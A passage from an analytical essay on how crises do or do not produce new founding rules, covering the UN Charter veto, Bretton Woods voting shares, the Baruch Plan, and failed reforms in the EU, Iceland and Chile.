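The four governments negotiated over the American text at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between 21 August and 7 October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and refused to meet the Chinese, so the Americans and British met each of them in turn. Hull wrote in his memoirs that the agreed draft contained every essential point of the draft he had given the Russians and the British. The British may have contributed more than that implies. Gladwyn Jebb of the Foreign Office and the historian Charles Webster had been planning for years, although Winston Churchill took little interest and sometimes hindered them. Andrew Ehrhardt's study of the Foreign Office, which van der Merwe and Hadshar find convincing, argues that London let Washington take the credit to keep American opinion favourable.

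Private groups also claimed some credit for the American proposal. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe a report by the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, founded by the historian James Shotwell, as the basis of that proposal, but their account of the subcommittee's 45 meetings makes this hard to accept in full. Shotwell sat on the subcommittee, and Clark Eichelberger of the League of Nations Association later joined it, so it is probably impossible to tell which ideas came from inside the government.

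The published Dumbarton Oaks proposals omitted the Security Council's voting rule and noted that the question was still under consideration, although Van der Merwe and Hadshar include voting procedures among the matters agreed there. The Soviet delegates wanted a great power to have a veto even in disputes to which it was a party, and the Americans and British did not. The U.S. State Department's *Establishment of the United Nations organization* lists three memoranda by Pasvolsky between 8 and 13 January 1945 and a British embassy paper the day after, so officials were still working on the organisation weeks before the leaders met at Yalta.

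At Yalta, in February 1945, Joseph Stalin accepted an American compromise. A permanent member could veto any non-procedural decision, but it would have to abstain when the Council voted on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to support separate Assembly seats for the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia. The three leaders also decided to invite only states that had joined the Allies by 1 March. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* records that Edward Stettinius, Hull's successor, had worried in January that six Latin American countries might miss the conference. All six qualified before the deadline.

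When the San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, the great powers had already fixed the main organs, their powers and the Council's voting rule. Fifty states signed the Charter on 26 June. At the conference, Latin American delegates helped to secure an article protecting the right of collective self-defence, which mattered to them because of their regional arrangements. The State Department had screened the campaigning groups to exclude both isolationists and supporters of world government. These groups got the word "education", a commission on human rights and an article on consulting private organisations into the Charter, but they had no influence on security, the veto or the future of colonies. The Americans also had a secret advantage because they were intercepting foreign governments' diplomatic cables.

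### Why the veto was close to inevitable

The UN Charter changed who could block a decision about war and peace. Nearly any member of the League's Council could block one. In the new Security Council of eleven, such a decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France. The six elected members could no longer block a decision individually, and it now took five of them acting together. In exchange, the Council gained the power to impose sanctions and use force, and its decisions bind every UN member. This was a constitution-scale change because it replaced the voting rule, the enforcement powers and the body in charge.

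The great powers would hardly have accepted the UN Security Council without a veto. In 1945 the planners expected it to have substantial forces, which members would provide under special agreements, and no American senator was likely to vote for an organisation that could send American troops to war against the US government's wishes. Once the United States had a veto, the Soviet Union would have demanded one too, since it expected the other members to outvote it. Each great power could also have blocked any version of the Charter that left it without a veto, because the Charter could take effect only after all five great powers and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

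The smaller states tested this at San Francisco. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led an attempt to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto. Tom Connally, a Democratic senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would destroy it. Evatt's amendment lost by twenty votes to ten. The fifteen abstentions suggest that many delegates disliked the rule but believed Connally's warning.

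Other features could easily have turned out differently. France owed its permanent seat largely to Churchill, who wanted another European power to balance American influence in the West. Van der Merwe and Hadshar say the French had to be persuaded to take it. But the Dumbarton Oaks text had already promised France a seat "in due course", so the matter was largely settled by the San Francisco conference. The French government did refuse an invitation to co-sponsor the conference, because it had played no part in drawing up the proposals.

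The breadth of the veto was also uncertain. In San Francisco the Soviet delegation argued that a permanent member could prevent the Council from even discussing a dispute. The conference was close to breaking down over this in early June, when Stalin gave way in a conversation in Moscow with Harry Hopkins, an envoy of the new president, Harry Truman. Stalin's personal decision seems to have settled the matter.

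Van der Merwe and Hadshar place the decisive moment later, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union both used the veto on lesser matters within a couple of years and so set a habit of obstruction. The UN's voting record does not support this claim about the United States, which cast its first veto in March 1970. The Soviet Union cast its first in February 1946. The broad reading of the veto also existed before this practice developed. On 7 June 1945, before anyone signed the Charter, the sponsoring governments declared that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a question was procedural, which gave any power that wanted a wide veto a text to rely on.

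The five permanent members of the Security Council also protected the arrangement against later change. An amendment to the UN Charter needs the support of two thirds of the UN's members, including all five. A conference to review the Charter, intended for 1955, never met.

### Avoiding Wilson's mistake

Roosevelt had campaigned for the League as the Democrats' candidate for vice-president in 1920, and lost. He and Truman treated the Senate as a party to the negotiation. The House passed a resolution in favour of international machinery to keep the peace in September 1943, and the Senate passed a similar one in November, so both chambers had endorsed the principle before there was a text to attack. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican and former isolationist, became a main figure in the delegation at San Francisco. John Foster Dulles, the party's best-known adviser on foreign policy,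 also went.

The State Department also ran its first large publicity campaign. It sent an eight-page pamphlet with the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people and distributed a film, *Watchtower Over Tomorrow*. The Woodrow Wilson Foundation nearly bankrupted itself by mailing out 318,000 copies of the proposals. The American Legion's national commander wrote to its 12,000 posts urging support. Another group released a million copies of a cartoon brochure called *From the Garden of Eden to Dumbarton Oaks*.

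Van der Merwe and Hadshar report polls showing that public awareness and support grew in the United States. In December 1944, 43 per cent of Americans had heard of Dumbarton Oaks, rising to 52 per cent in February and 60 per cent in March. By April, 94 per cent knew about the San Francisco conference. Support for the conference rose from 60 per cent after Roosevelt's address to Congress in January to 80 per cent after Yalta.

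These figures are weaker evidence of the campaign's effect than they appear. Knowing that a conference is about to happen takes less effort than knowing what was in a diplomatic draft, so the 94 per cent is not comparable with the earlier figures. The jump in support followed a widely reported summit of the three Allied leaders, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the pamphlets. Pearl Harbor had also done much to discredit isolationism before the campaign started. Bringing in the Republicans probably mattered more, because Wilson had lacked votes in the Senate. On 28 July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

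### Bretton Woods and the power of the creditor

The rules for money followed a similar course about a year earlier. John Maynard Keynes, then an adviser to the British Treasury, wrote his first plan in September 1941. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury had a rival draft by early 1942, and the two governments published their proposals in April 1943. Both men wanted to prevent a return to the competitive devaluations and trade barriers of the 1930s, but they disagreed about who should pay when one country bought more from abroad than it sold.

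Keynes proposed a clearing union, a kind of bank for central banks. A country in deficit could draw on an automatic overdraft, and countries with large surpluses or large deficits would pay a charge on them. He thought this would push creditors as well as debtors to correct the imbalance. White proposed a fund that could lend only what its members had paid in.

The choice mattered greatly to the United States because it was bound to be the main creditor after the war. Overdrafts under Keynes's plan could have reached about $26 billion, including an American share of about $3 billion. If every other country had spent its full overdraft on American goods, the United States would have had to accept about $23 billion in credits. The International Monetary Fund that came out of the conference had a pool of $8.8 billion. The American contribution was $2.75 billion, roughly an eighth of the $23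 billion it might have had to accept under Keynes's plan.

British and American experts issued a joint statement in April 1944 that followed White's design. Delegates of 44 countries then met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July. White chaired the commission on the Fund, while Keynes chaired the one on what became the World Bank, which left him little time for the clauses he cared about most.

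The delegates gave each member of the Fund 250 votes, plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the amount it had to contribute. The United States therefore had

250 + (2,750,000,000 / 100,000) = 27,750 votes,

or about 28 per cent of the 99,000 votes that all 44 countries would have held together. Britain had 13,250, or about 13 per cent. Since an amendment needed four fifths of the votes, the United States could block one alone. It had a veto over the rules without any clause that called it one.

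The "scarce currency" clause gave Britain some protection. It let other members restrict purchases from a country whose surpluses had drained the Fund of its currency, and everyone knew that country would probably be the United States. But Britain depended on American supplies to fight the war and on American credit after it. In December 1945 Parliament approved membership of the Fund together with a $3.75 billion loan from Washington, and the loan's terms required Britain to make sterling convertible much sooner than the Fund's rules did.

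### Settlements designed before the victory

| | UN Charter | International Monetary Fund |
|---|---|---|
| American drafting in earnest | From early 1942 | From early 1942 |
| Agreed text before the full conference | October 1944, voting rule in February 1945 | April 1944 |
| Full conference | 50 states, two months | 44 states, three weeks |
| American means of blocking an amendment | A formal veto | 28 per cent of the votes |
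| Needed to take effect | All five permanent members and a majority of the rest | States holding 65 per cent of the quotas |

The difference shown in the last row mattered in practice. Soviet delegates negotiated at Bretton Woods, but their government never joined the Fund. Its share of the quotas, less than 14 per cent, was too small to block the agreement, which took effect in December 1945. If the Soviet Union had refused to ratify the Charter, the United Nations could not have been created in that form. A monetary agreement could work without the Soviet Union, but an agreement to prevent war between the great powers made little sense unless it included them all.

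The two cases had similar timing. Both conferences met during the war, and in July 1945, while Japan was still fighting, Congress approved American membership of the Fund and the Senate approved the Charter. The Senate had first voted on the League a year after the armistice, when the parties had returned to their usual quarrels and many Americans wanted no further involvement in Europe. Arden's parliament illustrated this danger earlier, when it rejected a treaty after trade had recovered. The planners of the 1940s largely avoided it by finishing early.

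Ikenberry's *After Victory* places the bargain after the war is won, but in 1944 and 1945 the expectation of victory was enough to bring states to an agreement. It was already clear how much stronger the United States would be, and Britain and the Soviet Union still needed its help. The League of Nations had lost its credibility before the war, when it failed to stop Japan in Manchuria or Italy in Ethiopia. The war made a new agreement urgent and gave it a clear leader, but the text took several years to draft.

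Because the Charter was designed early, it does not address atomic weapons, which were first tested twenty days after the signing and soon dominated relations between the Security Council's permanent members. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of these weapons, failed.

### Do such limits bind the strong?

The voting rules of 1944 and 1945 raise a doubt about Ikenberry's bargain, because the leading state wrote both sets so that it could avoid being constrained. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions can limit a dominant state's power. He argued that an institution controlled by the strong can restrain only the weak, while one independent of the strong lacks the means to restrain them.

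Glaser (2019) adds that binding fails when weaker states need it most. Breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation, but when the stakes are high enough, the gain can outweigh the damage, and governments tend to discount future damage. He takes three examples from Schweller. The United States refused to back Britain and France over Suez in 1956, adopted a new nuclear strategy in the 1960s against its allies' wishes, and opened relations with China in the 1970s without consulting Japan. Glaser admits that these cases don't address the weaker states' greatest fear, which is that the dominant power will turn on them. He prefers the example of West Germany. British and French leaders did not trust a purely European institution to restrain a rearmed Germany, so they insisted on an American military presence.

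The end of the gold link is probably a better test than Suez, because it involved a central promise of the Bretton Woods system. The United States had promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price when foreign governments asked, and it did so for a quarter of a century. In August 1971, with US gold reserves running down, President Richard Nixon stopped the exchange without consulting the Fund.

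The best defence of institutions is that they can change what leaders want, and what tools they have, long before those leaders consider breaking the rules. Robert Jervis makes this argument in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, his exchange with Nau and Schweller, though he concedes that a major power will break the rules when its leaders decide that it must, and he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry on the United States. West Germany, for example, never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Tariff agreements increased trade, which created more businesses with a reason to support further agreements. An alliance that could not prevent a war in a crisis might still keep relations good enough that the crisis never happens.

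Schweller answers that such a claim is very hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that there would have been more violations without the institution. He proposes a test. If Jervis is right, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the dominant state declines. If they break them more often as it declines, they had been complying because of its power. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits his own argument and considers the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The assault came from the state that had built the order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the order bound that state.

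Henry Nau, the third participant in the exchange, points out that in Ikenberry's own account, the size of the victor's lead and the kind of states involved determine whether binding institutions appear. The institutions may therefore result from trust among democracies more than they create it. The evidence from 1944 and 1945 fits this reading fairly well. American leaders accepted rules but kept the power to block any change to them, and allied governments signed anyway.

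Western European governments had reasons to join that did not depend on strong limits on American power. As Glaser explains, a weaker state may join an arrangement that offers little protection against its most powerful member if the benefits outweigh the risks, if its alternatives are worse, or if it believes that member has no wish to exploit it. Western European governments thought the United States fairly benign because it was a democracy and had historically been reluctant to get involved in Europe's security. A government that saw the leading state as a rival would have needed much firmer guarantees before signing.

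## Why do many crises end without a new settlement?

To explain why some crises lead to a new settlement, we also need to study those that don't. A researcher who studied only 1787, 1944 and 1945 would find an emergency behind every new set of rules and might conclude that emergencies produce them. Suppose that ten out of 100 crises led to a new settlement, and that reformers had a draft ready in all ten, but also in 60 of the other 90. Crises with a draft then led to a settlement in 10 cases out of 70, or about 14 per cent, and crises without one never did. In this invented example a draft is necessary but usually not enough, and we can only see that it is usually not enough by including the crises that ended without a settlement.

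Capoccia calls the failures "negative cases" and gives an American example. Stephen Skowronek had argued that some presidents take office opposed to an already weak governing coalition and then build a new one. Curt Nichols and Adam Myers found presidents who had the same opening but failed to build a new coalition. They concluded that in such cases the rebuilding may still happen, but much more slowly.

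The five attempts below failed at different points, and not all of them came close enough to change to count as near misses.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had prepared for the State Department. The consultants thought inspectors could not reliably catch a government secretly building bombs, so they wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a national government would then be an obvious violation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

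President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American case, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the changes he made. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he added punishments that no great power could veto. His speech to the Commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out these main terms:

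- An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
- One of its earliest tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working and the punishments were fixed.
- No state could use its veto in the Security Council to protect a violator.

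This would have been constitution-scale change, since it gave a new body authority over states, removed a veto and added enforcement powers. Baruch defended the last term by arguing that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That would leave the Council little time to debate.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of information and see that states kept the agreement. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

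### Who goes first?

Each plan asked the other side to give up its main protection first. Suppose that a completed agreement would be worth 10 units to each side, and that a side which goes first and is then deserted loses 40. If *p* is the chance that the other side will follow through, going first makes sense only when

10*p* > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.8.

Few people in Washington or Moscow had that much confidence in the other government in 1946. The usual remedy is to divide the agreement into small steps. If a government loses only 5 when the other side deserts after the first step, the condition becomes 10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), and any chance above one in three that the other side will comply is enough. American planners had proposed stages since November 1945, largely for this reason.

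Some steps in an agreement cannot be divided into smaller ones. Under the American plan for international control of atomic energy, inspectors would have located the Soviet mines and plants. The Soviet government could not then have made them secret again, and American bombers would have known where to find them. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to proceed. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. The Soviet alternative was just as one-sided, because it would have removed the American bombs before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was building.

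Zaidi and Dafoe see a more general obstacle, which is that monitoring intrusive enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviets.

The veto attracted more attention, though it probably mattered less. Wallace, Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which the other states could wage without the Council's permission. Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto in atomic matters was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

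### Ten votes to none

The Soviet position shifted slightly that autumn. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. Gromyko later accepted that these bodies could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

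The Commission voted on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, gives the result as ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Commission could only send a report to the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote.

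Kihss described the vote as a triumph and called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative* (1947) took the vote as a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But a cable home from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) lists Gromyko's objections, including that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should come first. He had taken the same position in June, so the two sides were no closer on the order of steps, whatever they had agreed about inspection.

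In March 1947 the Security Council sent the question of international atomic control back to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission's second report, in September 1947, settled nothing, and in its third, in May 1948, the Commission admitted a stalemate (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress). On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution that had won nine votes to two in the Council, with Ukraine also voting against (U.S. State Department, 1948). The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test (Wu, 1972).

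Holloway doubts that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible, or even wanted one. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-looking counterproposal served that purpose. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

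American support was not much firmer. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their lead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry too primitive to catch up soon. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda, and that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. To find circumstances that might have led to agreement, they have to imagine changes as large as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two powers.

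Their case is persuasive, and it means the Baruch Plan was not close to being adopted, despite the lopsided vote. Fear of atomic war was widespread, but the governments holding the vetoes did not think they would be worse off without a treaty, because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union expected to get it. Neither had yet reached the point where, in the invented league, Arden prefers a new treaty to the old one.

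The UN Charter provided another chance to renegotiate it. If no review conference had met within ten years, the General Assembly had to consider calling one in 1955. Calling it required a majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven members of the Security Council, so no permanent member could veto the decision. In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should meet "at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed over a Soviet vote against. The committee assigned to choose a date never did. All five permanent members still had to ratify any amendment, and the scheduled review did not change what any of them would lose by refusing, so a conference could have done little while they were at odds.

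### The European constitution and its second life

The European Union's constitutional treaty got much further. A Convention of 105 members, drawn from governments, national parliaments and the Union's own institutions, spent sixteen months on a draft. The governments then argued for another year, mainly over voting weights, before all 25 signed the treaty in Rome in October 2004. It would have given the Union a longer-serving president of the European Council (where the heads of government meet), a foreign minister and a binding charter of rights. Most laws would have needed the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population.

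Every member still had to ratify the treaty, and ten planned referendums. Spain voted yes by a wide margin in February 2005. On 29 May, 54.7 per cent of French voters said no, on a turnout of 69 per cent. Three days later, 61.5 per cent of Dutch voters did the same, on a turnout of 63 per cent. The Dutch vote was only advisory, but the government accepted it. Within a week, Britain suspended its plans for a referendum.

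No small amendment would have satisfied both electorates. In European Commission surveys taken just after the votes, French opponents most often mentioned jobs and the state of the economy. Dutch opponents most often cited a lack of information, followed by the loss of national sovereignty.

Sixteen of the EU's 25 members eventually approved the constitutional treaty. The American rule of 1787, which required nine of thirteen states to ratify, would have required eighteen. Two of the members that shelved the treaty after the French and Dutch votes might well have made up the difference. But a lower threshold helps only if the other states can do without the one that refuses, and a European constitution would have made little sense without France, just as the UN Charter would have without the Soviet Union.

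There was also no emergency. The Treaty of Nice was clumsy, especially with ten new members, but it worked. French voters who disliked the new text could reject it and keep the existing rules.

The governments then put most of the constitution's contents into the Lisbon Treaty, signed in December 2007. It kept the new president, the voting rule, the binding charter of rights, the foreign minister under a different title, and a clause that let a member leave. It dropped the word "constitution" and the article on the Union's flag and anthem, and it moved the statement that European law prevails over national law into an attached declaration. Because Lisbon amended the old treaties instead of replacing them, governments could argue that it needed only parliamentary approval, which is how France and the Netherlands ratified it. Ireland held a referendum in June 2008 and rejected the treaty, with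 53.4 per cent against. It then obtained assurances on several points, including a guarantee that every member would keep a commissioner, and approved the treaty in a second referendum in October 2009, with 67.1 per cent in favour.

The treaty took effect that December, four and a half years after the French vote. This resembles the slower rebuilding that Nichols and Myers found after presidents missed their chance. Voters did not endorse the constitution as a founding act, but much of its content survived as amendments. People in both countries still argue over whether that was a sensible repair or a way around the voters.

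### 2008: the old rules were good enough for those who could change them

In October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown called for a new Bretton Woods. The following March, Zhou Xiaochuan, the governor of China's central bank, suggested replacing the dollar as the main reserve currency with one that the International Monetary Fund would manage. The crisis was severe, it had started in the country that led the system, and the leaders of the twenty largest economies were meeting every few months. No new settlement followed, which suggests that a severe shock and a forum for negotiation are not enough to produce one.

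Eric Helleiner's *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) finds that the 2008 financial crisis produced very little of the change people expected. The dollar remained the world's main currency, and investors bought more of it when panic was at its worst. Governments tightened financial regulation but still left markets largely free to allocate money across borders. The new Financial Stability Board had no treaty behind it and could not compel anyone, though some officials had presented it as a fourth pillar of the world economy beside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The G20 leaders' summits mattered less than they appeared to. In Helleiner's account, the US Federal Reserve did more to contain the crisis by lending dollars to foreign central banks. These loans peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008.

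Daniel Drezner accepts that the basic structure survived and thinks this is good. In *The System Worked* (2014), he notes that trade and output at first fell about as fast after 2008 as they had after 1929, but they recovered much sooner, and governments avoided a tariff war like that of the 1930s. International institutions provided emergency money and helped keep markets open. On this view, there was no great renegotiation because the existing rules had worked.

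The two books disagree less than their titles suggest, because Helleiner asks whether the rules changed and Drezner asks whether the results were tolerable. They mainly disagree about who deserves credit for those results. If most of the credit belongs to the Federal Reserve, then the system "worked" partly because one country's central bank chose to help, though it had no international obligation to do so and could choose whom to lend to. Drezner's evidence on trade does not settle who deserves the credit.

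Both accounts may help explain why the rules held. Drazen and Grilli argued that relief from a crisis can delay reform, and the rescue of 2008 was quick enough to remove much of the pressure for reform. The rescue also left the United States comfortable with arrangements that nobody could change without its consent. Amending the Fund's founding agreement takes 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States had almost 17 per cent. In 2010 the members agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share of the votes. Congress took five years to approve the change, which reduced the American share by only about a fifth of a percentage point and left its veto intact.

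Nobody responded to the 2008 crisis with a full draft of a new monetary order, and there is no sign that Washington seriously considered one, so the crisis was not a near miss. It is still useful evidence because it shows how large a shock the old rules can survive when the main veto player still prefers them.

### Iceland: a draft that parliament never voted on

Iceland's three main banks failed within days of each other in October 2008, and protests brought down the government in January 2009. The new governing parties promised to replace the 1944 constitution, which was largely adapted from an older Danish one. In November 2010 a forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, discussed what the new text should contain. Voters then elected 25 people from more than 500 candidates to write it. Members of parliament could not stand. Turnout was below 40 per cent, and in January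 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because of flaws in how it was run. Parliament then appointed nearly all the winners to a Constitutional Council with the same task.

The Council posted its drafts online, took public comments, and approved 114 articles unanimously in July 2011. The articles made natural resources outside private ownership the property of the nation, gave every vote equal weight, and let 10 per cent of voters demand a referendum on a new law. Just under half the electorate took part in an advisory referendum in October 2012, and 67 per cent voted to base a new constitution on the draft.

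To amend the old constitution, parliament had to pass the text, call a general election, and pass it again unchanged in the new parliament. With an election due in April 2013, the opposition made long speeches to run out the time. Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the Council, says that 32 of the 63 members, a bare majority, had publicly declared their support. The bill never came to a final vote. In March the leaders of both governing parties instead joined a smaller party in proposing a temporary amendment rule that would let a later parliament change the constitution without an election in between.

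Gylfason blames politicians who protected their own interests, and the ratification rule allowed them to do so. It required Parliament to approve a text that would have redistributed its seats and exposed its laws to referendums. Equal votes would also have reduced the extra weight of the rural districts, where the two main opposition parties were strong.

But the draft was further from adoption than one might think from the count of 32. The new parliament would also have had to approve it, and the same two parties won 38 of the 63 seats in April. The referendum had not shown overwhelming support either. About 73,000 of some 237,000 registered voters, or 31 per cent, voted for the draft. The temporary rule parliament adopted required the support of 40 per cent of them, so the same vote would not have met it. By 2013 the economy was growing again, and many voters cared more about their mortgages,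 which the Progressive Party had promised to reduce.

### Chile: two drafts, two rejections

A rise in metro fares in Santiago set off mass protests in October 2019, and the anger soon spread to pensions, health care and the constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. On 15 November, most parties in Congress agreed on a process for replacing it. Voters would decide whether they wanted a new constitution, an elected body would write it, and voters would approve or reject the text in a second referendum. In October 2020, 78 per cent voted for a new constitution.

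In May 2021 Chileans elected a convention of 155 members, with equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for indigenous peoples. Each article needed two thirds of the votes, a rule the parties had expected to force left and right to compromise. But the main right-wing list won only 37 seats, short of the 52 it needed to block an article, so independents and the left could write the text without it. Their 388 articles defined Chile as a "plurinational" state, recognised indigenous systems of justice, guaranteed a long list of social rights and replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber.

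On 4 September 2022, 62 per cent of Chilean voters rejected the draft constitution, and it lost in every region. A change in who voted explains part of the swing, because voting was voluntary in 2020 but compulsory in 2022.

| | October 2020: a new constitution? | September 2022: this draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5.9 million | 4.9 million |
| No | 1.6 million | 7.9 million |

Even if everyone who had voted yes in 2020 had done so again, they would have made up only about 46 per cent of the valid votes in 2022. The convention's large majority had come from people who chose to vote, and its draft also needed votes from people who had stayed at home. Inflation of about 14 per cent, President Gabriel Boric's unpopularity and widespread false claims about the draft also hurt its chances. Politicians on both sides had promised to try again if the draft failed, which made voting no less risky.

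The second attempt started with more controls. The parties in Congress agreed on twelve principles that any text had to respect, and appointed 24 experts to write a first version. An elected council could then amend it by a three-fifths vote. This time the right won the council. The Republican Party, which had not wanted a new constitution, became the largest group, and it and the more moderate right had enough votes to amend the draft without other parties. They did so, and on 17 December 2023 about 56 per cent of voters rejected that draft as well.

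Chileans rejected one draft constitution from the left and one from the right within sixteen months, so the old constitution stayed. In both rounds, one side had enough seats to write the text without the other, but then needed approval from voters it had not had to persuade while drafting. One lasting change from these years came through the ordinary procedure in August 2022, shortly before the first rejection, when Congress lowered the majority needed for constitutional amendments to four sevenths.

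### Comparing the failures

The table applies the six-item test of capacity to the five cases. Some entries are open to dispute, particularly those on delegates' authority.

| Item | Atomic control, 1946 | EU constitution, 2005 | Finance, 2008 | Iceland, 2010–13 | Chile, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor with standing | Yes, the UN | Yes, the heads of government | Yes, the twenty largest economies | Partly: a court annulled the first election | Yes, Congress, then the voters |
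| Worked-out draft | Two rival plans | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Delegates with authority | Weak on the Soviet side | Yes | Yes | Weak: an advisory council without politicians | Yes |
| Rule that one holdout cannot block | No | No | No | No: opponents could run out the clock | Yes |
| Route to ratification | Through the Security Council | 25 separate approvals | Through the Fund, with an American veto | Through two parliaments that would lose power | A referendum agreed in advance |
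| Means of enforcement | In dispute | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes |

Chile meets all six items and still failed twice to reach a new settlement, so meeting them does not guarantee one. The items measure whether reformers can produce a text and put it to a decision, but not whether the people deciding will approve it. A seventh item could be whether the drafters needed the support of the groups who would later ratify the text. But because this item is derived from Chile's experience, Chile cannot count as evidence for it.

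In the other four cases, someone with a veto could refuse reform and keep an arrangement they found tolerable. This fits the American case, where holdouts gave way once nine states had ended the option of keeping the old Confederation by ratifying the Constitution. But this pattern is easy to find afterwards, because anyone who refuses a reform must in some sense have preferred the alternative. To use it for prediction, an observer would have to work out in advance what each party would be left with if it refused.

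Five cases cannot show how often crises lead to new settlements, or how much each item improves the odds. They also mix two states with three international bodies, and a refusal in a national referendum is different from a refusal by a nuclear power. The selection is also skewed, since four of the five left a full text, which is partly why people remember them. Four of the five stopped at or near final approval, but this does not show that most attempts fail at that stage, because comparisons like this one rarely include crises in which nobody called a meeting or wrote a draft.

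## Are rules written in a crisis good rules, and do they last?

A crisis may help reformers get new basic rules adopted, but it doesn't make the rules good. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, argued that the conditions that make people willing to write a constitution also make them likely to write it badly. Drafters need calm because they are making rules for future generations, but calm countries rarely write new constitutions, and people with unlimited time may never agree. Attempts at constitutional reform in Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 stalled because nothing made them urgent.

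Elster thought that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis, with Sweden's 1974 constitution as one of the few exceptions. Later data suggest a looser link. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) reports that about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a military conflict, an economic or domestic crisis, a coup, or a change of regime or territory. Some of these may be coincidences, since some countries have a coup or an economic crisis every few years.

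Drafting a constitution is also usually slow. In a random sample of 148 constitutions, Ginsburg and colleagues found that the process took 16 months on average, with a median of 10. American occupation officials drafted the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in little more than a week, but the whole process took eight months. Under Romania's royal dictatorship in 1938, only fifteen days passed between the arrival of a new cabinet and the king's promulgation of the constitution. The one month proposed for a convention on advanced AI would be a tenth of the median.

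### What a crisis does to the drafters

Elster sorts drafters' motives into interest, passion and reason, which he defines as impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. He argues that people who draft a constitution in a crisis may be acting on passion themselves. That is his objection to the common defence of constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself while sober against what it might do when drunk. The French constitution of 1791 had a single chamber and no court that could strike down its laws, so little could stop a majority from acting on impulse. Lasting prejudices are just as hard to keep out of a constitution. Ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting of their country's constitution in 1990 and 1991, and they used that control to adopt provisions against a Turkish-speaking Muslim minority that were among the most illiberal in Eastern Europe.

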